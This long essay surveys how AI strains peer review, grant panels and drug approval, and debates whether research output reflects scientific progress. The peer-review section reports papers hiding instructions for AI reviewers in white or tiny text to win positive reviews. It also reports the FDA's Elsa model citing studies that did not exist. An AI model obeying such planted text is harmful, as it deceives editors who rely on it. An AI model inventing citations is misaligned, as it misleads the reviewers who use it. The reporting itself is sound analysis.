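An unreadable proof need not stay unreadable. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that the aim of mathematics is public knowledge, not a rewarding journey for mathematicians, and that people can study and generalise any AI proof written in a readable form. The May result supports his argument. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies ask those companies to write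 up their proofs readably, formalise them where possible, and pay for the work of understanding them without directing it. These requests are compatible with Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), in which a summit of 32 mathematicians recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice.

Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers state whether anyone can explain why an AI's result holds, and that people focus first on the results that many others depend on. By the second proposal, the Riemann proof should be a high priority.

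## Limits of peer review, funding and regulatory approval

Mathematicians checked the Riemann proof within a day because everybody wanted to know whether it was right, but ordinary papers have to wait for review. Referees, grant panels and drug regulators have limited time, and many critics of automated science expect AI to produce work faster than these people can examine it.

### The arithmetic of a queue

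Suppose a journal receives 200 papers a month and its reviewers can handle 120. The backlog grows by 80 papers a month, however good the papers are. After a year, 960 papers are waiting, and a new one must wait eight months for review. If AI then helps authors write 400 papers a month, the journal still decides on only 120.

If each paper takes five hours of reviewing, the reviewers have 600 hours a month between them.

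- Ration. The journal takes only 120 papers a month, and the authors of the other 80 go elsewhere.
- Lower scrutiny. Reviewers spend three hours on each of the 200 papers instead of five.
- Add capacity. The journal finds two thirds more reviewers, or gives the existing ones software that does two hours' work on every paper.

If reviewers spend three hours on each paper instead of five, they may be scrutinizing it less, or software may be doing the other two hours' work. Timesheets would look the same in both cases, so judging whether scrutiny has fallen requires checking whether the software really does that work.

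Reviewers can also screen papers before reviewing them in full. Suppose they have 600 hours for 200 papers. If half an hour per paper is enough to identify the worst half, screening takes 100 hours and leaves five hours for each of the other 100 papers. But this works only if reviewers can recognize weak papers quickly, and language models are very good at making a weak paper look competent.

### Rationing at arXiv and STOC

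Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free server, usually before any journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions more than doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month as a stopgap while it improves its tools.

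Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many poor papers and take up so much of the moderators' time that good papers can wait for days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). arXiv had already tried narrower measures. It stopped accepting unreviewed survey articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and announced one-year bans for submitting AI slop.

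Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Doubling in two years requires growth of nearly 3% a month. The cap may therefore have slowed growth a little, though one month is far too short to tell. Because the cap applies per person, total submissions can also keep growing if more people submit.

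The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv chose this bottleneck by tying the amount of science that can enter the record to the hours its volunteers can spare. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) can get around it by rotating submitters, while a student with three finished thesis chapters has to hold one back. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. She would rather have authors attach their data, code and records, and have machines check whether the results follow from them.

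Avasthi is right that a universal cap is a clumsy response to a problem that a few authors cause. Her alternative would work well for papers whose statistics a computer can recalculate, but much less well for papers whose main weakness is a bad question. Somebody also has to build the tools, and arXiv says it needs the time to do that.

STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or more if they did nothing, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. A conference has to decide on every paper by a fixed date, so extra submissions reduce the attention each one gets instead of creating a backlog. If only one committee member read each paper, the 99 members would have about 17 papers each, compared with about eight for 800 submissions.

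STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems. The committee responded with several experimental rules. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it, but reviewers are supposed to form their own judgement. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work.

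The video requirement is the cleverest of these rules because it requires almost no work from the committee but is hard to meet for anyone who can't explain their own theorem. Watching every video once would take the committee about 700 hours, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* says that reviewers don't have to watch any. They may still reject a paper solely because its talk is poor. The rule didn't keep submissions down in its first year, though there might have been more without it. ICLR, a machine learning conference that STOC cites as a warning, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

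### Scarce attention and imitation judgement

*AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, by Lauri Lovén (2026), gives the general argument behind these cases. It holds that journals, universities and grant panels, whatever their origins, now serve to manage the scarce attention of qualified people. In peer review, a few experts read a paper closely so that everyone else can decide whether to read it.

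Lovén thinks AI is a bigger problem for peer review than some economists suggest. They say that AI lowers the price of prediction and leaves human judgement scarce, which would benefit journals, but Lovén argues that AI also imitates judgement convincingly. Once a referee's report takes seconds to generate, its existence no longer shows that anyone qualified has thought about the paper. Authors use AI to sound more persuasive and reviewers use it to keep up, and neither gains a lasting advantage. Lovén cites an estimate that AI had substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the reviews at some recent AI conferences.

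Lovén thinks the tightest limit is how much machine judgement a community will accept before it stops trusting the journals that rely on such judgement. He says better tools can't increase this acceptance, but he also says it grows when people verify what the machines have done. Better tools could surely help with that. This limit is plausible, but Lovén knows of nobody who systematically measures acceptance, so we have little idea how close science is to reaching the limit.

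Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of Science, argues in *AI in scientific publishing* (2026) that rigorous human checks of AI-generated papers are creating bottlenecks and making publishing slower and more expensive. Zhao Bin, of Fudan University in Shanghai, replied that Thorp counts the extra checking but not the labour that AI saves elsewhere in research. Zhao mostly blames universities that reward people for publishing a lot, as they did long before AI.

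Some journals seem to have lowered their scrutiny without deciding to. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes being asked three times in two months to review papers that he thought AI had substantially written. The journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, and he thought none of them had done so properly. When he complained, the editors said they would only let him mention it in his review. Munger identified the papers by their style, which is not a reliable test, but disclosure rules won't reduce the number of papers awaiting review if journals don't enforce them.

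Careful checking takes a lot of time. The scientists who rated referees' criticisms for Kim and colleagues spent about nine and a half minutes on each one, or 469 hours in all, which doesn't include any time spent revising papers.

### Whether AI can do the reviewing

The obvious reply is that AI can also reduce the backlog it creates. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, expect teams of AI agents to increase science's capacity to verify results as well as its output, although they agree that peer review in its current form can't handle the number of papers. AI can already produce reviews in large numbers, as it did in the AAAI-26 pilot described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, where the organisers used it to generate a review of each of 22,977 papers in under a day.

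Accuracy is harder to establish, because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a real paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, got round this by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting a crucial piece of it. These are some of the results:

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
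|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30 | 125 | Subscription |
| All 11 systems together | 93 | | |

At 30 cents a paper, the best system could have read everything arXiv received in September for about $12,000, so the cost of reading is not the constraint.

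Combining systems helped a great deal, but not as much as combining independent reviewers would have. If the 11 systems' misses had been independent, the chance of even one error escaping them all would have been only about 1.5%, but seven errors did. Several of the systems were the same model with different settings, and some errors were surely harder to catch than others. All seven missed errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion, and no system flagged the gap. Reviewers need to notice such gaps, because authors who test many things and report only the successes can make chance results look real.

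The larger difficulty is the comments that don't correspond to planted errors. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and on average seven matched a planted error. Some of the rest were probably right, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. Checking all 51 at the pace of Kim and colleagues' scientists would take about eight hours per paper, longer than the five hours assumed for a whole human review. An editor could check only the ten most serious comments in an hour and a half, as long as the system ranked them well.

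*The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes a dispute in which an anonymous author had AI agents re-examine the work of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and published a list of alleged errors. The author shared no data or code, so nobody could check the audit.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the results most favourable to AI. Scholars had submitted 124 papers to a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to write constructive reviews, and King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. GPT-5.5 judged the AI reviews better on every criterion, and the human reviews contained incorrect claims about three times as often. Because an AI judge might favour AI prose, King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to compare some of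 the reviews without knowing who had written them. The Chinese news site Sina (2026) reports that the editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 comparisons.

This is strong evidence that AI can write a better report than a well-paid expert, but King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improve more as a result. They also cite two journal comparisons with conflicting results. Human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles at BMJ Open, while editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

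AI and human reviewers still tend to find different things. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared Claude agents with graduate students on 72 data-analysis projects from a university course. The agents caught faulty code and invalid statistical methods that the students often missed, but they were worse at interpreting the results and suggesting better models. A journal could reasonably give the technical checks to AI and leave the rest to its referees. Lovén proposes a similar division, in which machines check numbers, citations and code while people judge whether a finding is sound and new.

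Authors have already tried to game AI reviewers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 papers on arXiv with instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review, hidden in white text or tiny letters. Software can strip out hidden text fairly easily. The polishing that Baumann and colleagues tested is harder to defend against, and the more weight editors give to an AI's score, the more authors gain by revising their drafts against the same AI. This is less of a concern when the AI lists specific errors, because an author who uses it to find and fix real mistakes has written a better paper.

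Peer review is therefore one of the weaker bottlenecks. Researchers can build on a paper before it has been reviewed, and an AI company can use its own results immediately. Funding and regulatory approval are stronger constraints, because researchers cannot spend a grant until a panel awards it and companies cannot sell a drug until a regulator approves it.

### Grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has accepted no more than six applications per lead researcher per calendar year since September 2025. When it announced the limit, the NIH said that some researchers had been submitting many applications, possibly with the help of AI, and that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. If each of those went to three reviewers, they would have required more than 120 reviews.

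The NIH also said that relatively few researchers submit more than six applications a year. The limit therefore stops extreme cases but does little about a general rise. If every applicant went from two applications a year to four, they would all stay within the limit, but the panels' work would double.

Extra reviewing capacity helps a funder less than it helps a journal, because a funder also has a fixed budget. If 500 people apply for 100 grants, one in five succeeds. If AI raises the number of applications to 1,000, only one in ten succeeds, even if a perfect AI panel reads them all overnight. The panel might choose better projects, and AI might make each grant go further, but more applications don't increase the money available for experiments.

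### Drug approval

Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accounts for a small part of the decade it takes to bring out a new drug, although people often blame the agency for all of it. Under an agreement with the industry that runs until September 2027, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of applications for new kinds of drug within ten months, or six months for drugs that promise a major improvement. These periods begin after a 60-day initial check, so companies wait about 12 or eight months in all.

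Insilico's timetable for its lung drug, rentosertib, allows nine months between the first Phase III results and approval for both preparing the application and regulatory review. If both were instant, the path from target to approval would be about 7% shorter.

Many good AI-designed drugs arriving at once could still overwhelm the reviewers. The FDA's main drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024, and ten times as many applications would need far more staff. The FDA is better placed than arXiv to hire them, because it charges more than $4 million for an application with clinical data and can adjust its total fees for workload. But staffing also depends on politics. In 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said that drug reviewers would keep their jobs, but it made no such promise to the colleagues they rely on.

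The FDA has also tried to add capacity with AI. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, a language model that summarises documents and compares drug labels. The next month, CNN reported that some employees said Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist. Today's models are much better, but a reviewer who has to check every citation saves less time than a demonstration would suggest.

The regulator affects the timetable much more through the trials it requires, and these requirements best support the claim that institutional limits are policy choices. The FDA has traditionally wanted two convincing trials, but US law allows it to accept one with supporting evidence. It can also accept an earlier measurement in place of a later one. Measuring rentosertib's effect after 12 weeks, as in its earlier trial, instead of 52 would save about nine months, as much as making the application and review instant.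 But doctors would be prescribing the drug without knowing whether its benefit lasts a year.

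## Research output compared with scientific progress

Scientific progress means growth in reliable, understood and usable knowledge, which is slow and hard to observe. Papers are easy to count, and people who judge science by them are relying on a quick substitute measure, much like a regulator who accepts a 12-week breathing test instead of waiting a year to assess a patient's health. Some critics of automated science think that research output and scientific progress diverged long before AI, and that AI will widen the gap.

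### The production-progress paradox

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between research output and scientific progress the "production-progress paradox". They point out that the yearly number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and that the seven largest national funders quadrupled their spending on research and development between 2000 and 2021. Yet they think progress has been flat or slowing on every available measure. They compare AI companies that speed up production to road builders who add lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

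*Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to the offices of two US senators, describes three ways AI could widen the gap between research output and scientific progress. Errors could spread through papers that nobody checks properly, attention could narrow to topics with plenty of data, and accurate prediction could replace understanding.

Their case that progress has slowed rests on five indicators, each of which has another possible explanation:

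| Indicator | Reported trend | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| How far papers displace earlier work | Down since 1945 | Missing references in old records, and longer reference lists in new papers |
| Distinct phrases in the titles of papers | Up until the early 2000s, then flat or down | Fields may have settled on a standard vocabulary |
| Scientists' ratings of Nobel-winning discoveries, 1910s to 1980s | About the same in every decade | The prizes cover only a few discoveries a year, however many there are |
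| Share of Nobel-winning discoveries less than 20 years old | Down from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015 | Good discoveries may have to queue longer for a prize |
| Economic or technical improvement per researcher | Down | Steady percentage growth may be too demanding a standard |

The queue for Nobel prizes could even mean the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, since it would grow if scientists made more great discoveries than the committees could reward. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every indicator is flawed, and say the decline in scientific progress is much clearer relative to effort than in total.

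If each paper now contributes less, one possible reason is that the easy discoveries have been made and each new one takes more work. In that case, progress would have been even slower without the extra papers, and AI that did more research would help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this explanation, because new tools keep opening new fields with easy questions. They put more blame on overproduction, in which case more papers would make things worse. The trends in the table can't show which explanation is right, because the number of papers per breakthrough would rise under either one.

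### The disruption index and its critics

The best-known indicator is the disruption index, also called the CD index. To calculate it for a paper, take every later paper, usually from the next five years, that cites either the paper or something in its reference list. Of these, F cite the paper but none of its references, B cite both, and R cite only the references. The index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

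The CD index measures how disruptive a paper is, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes earlier work obsolete, so later scientists stop citing that work. If six later papers cite a new paper but none of its references, two cite both, and 12 cite only the references, the new paper scores (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that scores had fallen steeply since the mid-20th century. Physics World's *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study* reports that the average score for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero.

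Critics soon found a problem with papers that seem to have no references. B and R are both zero for these papers, so a single citation gives them the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) reported that a bug in charting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the original study's histograms, though not from its averages. They then looked up 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references and found that 93 did have some. Older records are more often incomplete, so old papers look more disruptive than they were. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers scoring 1, the decline in disruptiveness almost vanished for papers.

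Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that much of this problem lay in the critics' own database. Of the works in it that could be matched to better records, a fifth weren't research. The database included 456 *For Dummies* guides and some of the *Captain Underpants* children's books. The database Park, Leahey and Funk had used contained 48 of the critics' 100 papers and had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. Even with the critics' own statistical correction, disruptiveness fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

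Nature published the criticism and a reply together in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", although Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of them work, still says that almost the entire decline disappears. Park's team makes the stronger argument about missing references, and some of the decline in the index probably remains after accounting for the criticism.

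A fall in the index may still have little to do with progress. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) show in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that longer reference lists push scores towards zero. The average article in Nature had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. A longer list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which raises R. If R rises from 12 to 32 in the example above, the score halves to 0.1, though the theory is just as good. After allowing for this, Petersen and his colleagues found a rise in disruption between 2005 and 2015 so small that they treat it as noise.

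The patent figures have a similar weakness. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) noticed that the original study left out citations to patents from before 1976, which made patents from the early 1980s seem to have few predecessors. According to heise online's *Measurement error*, including the older patents cuts the average score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09. The score for 2005 was 0.04, so most of the fall disappears.

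In the index's favour, Park and colleagues cite nearly 100 studies that report a decline, including some that analyse texts instead of citations. The index has also risen in young fields such as AI and fetal surgery, which a purely mechanical bias would not produce. But it rates AlphaFold, the most celebrated use of AI in biology, as not disruptive, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. This makes the index a poor guide to whether AI is speeding up science.

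### Research productivity

Economists measure scientific progress by its results instead of by citations. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate research productivity by dividing a technology's rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research productivity was falling in every area they examined. In *The great productivity stagnation*, Warsh quotes their estimate that it halves every 13 years for the United States as a whole.

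At that rate, a one-off tenfold increase in research effort would lose its advantage in about 43 years, and sooner if the faster research used up the easier ideas. That is still a long period of faster progress. This is the most solid evidence for the paradox, but it weakens the case for automating research the least, because it implies that more effort still produces more progress.

Whether researchers have become less productive also depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips became about 32 million times as dense over 25 doublings, so the latest doubling added far more density than the first. Needing 18 times as many researchers to achieve it means productivity has fallen if progress is measured by growth rates, but perhaps not if it is measured by what a chip can do.

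*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American companies now get more patents, on average, from a given amount of research, but that the growth remaining after allowing for patents has fallen. Patents are also a count of output, so a sceptic can read this as another case of the paradox, with companies producing more patents but getting less benefit from them.

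### More papers from the same scientists

AI has probably raised research output. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained software to detect text from language models in abstracts, then compared authors' output before and after their first flagged paper with that of similar authors who had none. Output among authors with flagged papers rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% on the social science server SSRN.

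These are correlations. A scientist in a productive spell posts more papers and so is more likely to have one flagged by the detector, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity. The jump is large and appears on all three servers, so adoption probably has some effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

The same study also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of reaching a journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for papers written with it. Referees and readers have therefore lost a rough but useful signal, just as review backlogs are growing.

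### Whether AI narrows attention

Johan Chu and James Evans argued in 2021 that large fields can stagnate because nobody can keep up with them. A scientist who reads 100 papers a year covers a tenth of a field that publishes 1,000 and a hundredth of one that publishes 10,000. Readers therefore stick to famous papers, so new ideas rarely get enough attention to displace old ones. Chu and Evans found that citations in large fields concentrate on papers that are already highly cited. This fits their explanation, but the fields they observed differ in age and subject as well as size.

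Evans later helped look for a similar effect from AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified the 310,957 papers that used AI, less than 1% of them. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

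The same study found that papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew equal-sized samples of papers with and without AI and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest point. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Researchers used AI most on topics with plenty of data, which may explain the narrower range.

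Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused any of this. The career advantages may partly reflect which scientists take up AI, though the advantages persisted among scientists with similar early careers. The estimates have also changed a great deal between versions. In a 2024 version, which *Response to ASAP Request for Information* cites, AI users published 67% more papers and led projects four years earlier.

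The measurements also don't fully support the conclusion, because the study compares AI papers with other papers rather than science before and after AI. Adding a few narrow papers to a broad literature doesn't make it narrower unless they replace broader work. The 22% figure may also have a harmless explanation. If a doctor and a geologist both use the same image-recognition method, they will cite the same paper but have no reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those citing other papers, which fits this explanation.

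Other evidence points towards broadening:

- Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited more books, slightly newer work and slightly less famous work. They also compared people who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google. After Bing gained a chatbot in February 2023, its users opened 26.3% more books, relative to Google's.
- *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to combine ideas in newer ways and attract more citations, depending on how scientists use the AI. This is a correlation as well.
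- Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied proteins that had no known structure until AlphaFold predicted one. Basic research on them rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structures were already known.

The Bing and AlphaFold comparisons deserve more weight than the others, because the change came from outside the groups studied and a comparison group shows roughly what would have happened without it. The results needn't conflict, since AI that works only where data are plentiful will draw scientists to the same topics, while AI that supplies missing data, as AlphaFold did, can lead them to neglected ones.

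### Errors that spread

Kapoor and Narayanan have collected reports of serious errors in more than 600 papers, from 30 fields, that used machine learning. A common error is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. Suppose a model learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, and some patients have scans in both the training set and the test set. The model can score well by recognising the patients, then fail at another hospital. Scientists who build on the result waste their time.

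In many of the surveys behind this count, most of the papers examined had errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that in many fields most research using AI may be flawed. The surveys are good evidence that the problem is widespread but weaker evidence of how common it is, because people tend to audit work they already suspect and the count includes no comparison with papers that used older statistics. A review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI comes close to measuring output without progress, since it found that none had produced a tool fit for clinical use.

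All of these errors predate the widespread use of language models, which can now catch many faults in code and statistics. But these checks will reduce errors in the literature only if people run them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that peer review seldom covers code, and that of 1,800 biomedical papers that promised to share data and code, 93% did not.

### Prediction and illusions of understanding

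Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements very accurately. Whenever a prediction failed, they added another small circle, or epicycle, to a planet's path. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will similarly make wrong theories in every field accurate enough for scientists to keep. They cite a model trained on 10 million orbits that predicted new ones very well without learning the law of gravity.

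Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, give a fuller account of how this could happen in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They describe three mistakes that scientists who trust AI may make about their own knowledge:

- An illusion of explanatory depth. They think they understand something better than they do, because the AI can predict it.
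- An illusion of exploratory breadth. They think they are considering every possible hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI can test.
- An illusion of objectivity. They think the AI has no point of view, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

In the battery laboratory, for instance, the AI might predict very accurately which powders conduct lithium ions, and the chemist could come to feel that she knows why. She would discover that she doesn't if she had to say what happens when sulphur replaces oxygen in a material unlike any the model has seen. She might also stop thinking about materials that the robots can't make.

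Messeri and Crockett argue from psychological research on how people rely on experts and tools, and don't measure how often scientists have illusions of understanding. It is plausible that scientists have them, and people had them about textbooks and colleagues long before AI. The illusions matter most where people still direct the research. A forecaster who expects AI to choose the questions as well can answer that a scientist's misunderstanding would then do little harm, though the scientist would also be less able to notice when the AI was wrong.

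### A parallel in software

Software developers adopted AI earlier and more heavily than most scientists, so their output may show what to expect in science. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. With a 180% increase, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

This looks like the production-progress paradox, but an ordinary bottleneck would also explain it. Under Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times faster would raise releases by 30% if coding were a little over a third of the work and the rest, such as deciding what to build and testing it, took as long as before. On this reading, the extra code does no harm and the 30% rise is a real gain. However, releases are also a measure of output, and people may or may not find the extra software useful.

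Science could do worse than software because customers complain about software that doesn't work, whereas a wrong paper can go unnoticed for years. But science could do better in fields where a computer can check the result.

### Replies to the paradox

When *Could AI slow science?* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that it answered the wrong claim. The commenter argued that AI company leaders are predicting what very different future systems will do, while Narayanan and Kapoor discuss tools like the language models of July 2025.

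The objection is largely right about the evidence, because the most common AI methods in the papers Hao and colleagues studied included support vector machines and other techniques far older than chatbots, and Kusumegi and colleagues' data stop in June 2024. It is also right about some of the mechanisms. The worry about epicycles applies to models that fit patterns, but is much weaker against AI that proves theorems. The limit on attention comes from human readers, so a system that fitted Karnofsky's definition of PASTA could avoid it by having AIs read one another's work.

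As long as universities reward publishing and people do the reading, better AI will make it easier to publish papers without making it easier to read them all. arXiv's monthly submissions doubled between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that this part of the argument has held up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect scientific institutions to catch up in the long run, so their disagreement with the forecasters is partly about how long that will take.

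A second reply is that measures of progress are too poor to support any paradox, and the dispute over the disruption index supports this. But anyone who rejects the measures also has no way to show that AI has sped science up. Amodei's prediction of a tenfold speedup starts from his own estimate of about one major discovery a year in biology, which is no more rigorous than a survey about Nobel prizes.

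The third reply, that solved open problems are progress by any measure, is convincing in mathematics. Nobody chose the Riemann hypothesis for an easy paper, and its proof came within months of solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and several Erdős problems. One such proof demonstrates a capability, but several in a single year are good evidence that mathematicians are getting answers to their long-standing questions faster.

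Counting solved problems also has dangers. OpenAI's 372 open problems surely varied in importance, and once companies compete over the count, they will have reason to pick easy ones. Solving problems can even slow a field down. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that colleagues began steering students away from the subject. Interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow and the most prestigious results had already been proved. AI could discourage people from entering many fields at once, although unlike Thurston it could also continue the work.

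Protein structure prediction is probably the best test outside mathematics, because AI essentially solved it in 2020. The solution moved basic research towards neglected proteins, progress that a count of papers would miss. But Hill and Stein find no sign so far that early-stage drug development has followed.

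## Delays between discovery and practical use

Discoveries often take decades to change what people make, buy or do. Michael Faraday discovered how to generate electricity with a moving magnet in 1831, but in 1900 most American factory machinery still ran on steam. Drug developers may likewise make more use of AlphaFold's structures in the future. Some critics of automated science argue that such delays would persist even if AI made ten times as many discoveries.

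### Invention, innovation and diffusion

In arguing that AI is a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns it into products people can use, and diffusion is the spread of those products as more people and firms adopt them. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo trace these stages to the economist Joseph Schumpeter in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*.

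Finding a material that conducts lithium ions twice as well would be an invention by the battery laboratory. Engineers would then have to build a battery with it that survives a thousand charges and that a factory can make by the million. Diffusion would happen as carmakers redesign their cars and drivers buy them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to speed up invention much more than adoption, which requires firms to reorganise, workers to learn new skills, and laws and habits to change. They were mainly discussing the adoption of AI itself. AI's discoveries face a second delay, since scientists first have to adopt AI and then everyone else has to adopt the discoveries.

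In practice the stages overlap. Factory owners worked out how to use electric motors well only after many of them had bought some.

### How factories took to electricity

In 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a technology whose benefits arrive slowly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives a fuller account.

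In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many of the first factories to electrify kept this arrangement, but used electric motors to turn sections of shaft, each driving a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the factory's design much the same. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed the heavy shafts, so buildings could be lighter and have only one storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and change one department without stopping the others.

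Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Its growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

David and Wright blame the delay mostly on old factories that still worked. It didn't pay to knock down a serviceable steam-powered plant, so owners waited until it wore out or until demand justified a new one. Electricity was also fairly expensive until large regional power stations brought the price down after about 1914.

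Electrification was not the only cause of the productivity surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. The evidence from individual factories does support a role for electricity. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, compares manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and finds that those who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't. (Better-run factories may have been quicker to electrify, which would exaggerate the effect.)

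The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Devine (1983) counts 45 years from the first electric motor in a factory to 1929, when electric motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery. Counting from Faraday's discovery more than doubles the delay.

### What each lag measures

Studies of how long science takes to become useful measure the delay between very different start and end points, though people often quote a single figure for it.

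Lags are shortest when measured to a patent or a first sale. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 large American firms about the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. About a tenth of these would have been impossible, or at least a year late, without recent academic research. Firms introduced this tenth an average of about seven years after the last academic finding each product or process needed. Mansfield counted only research less than 15 years old, which excluded long lags. But he also cites an earlier study without this limit, which found an average of 7.2 years.

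Lags can grow over time. According to *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, the average time between a scientific publication and its use in a clean-energy patent has risen since the 1980s from about five years to about eight.

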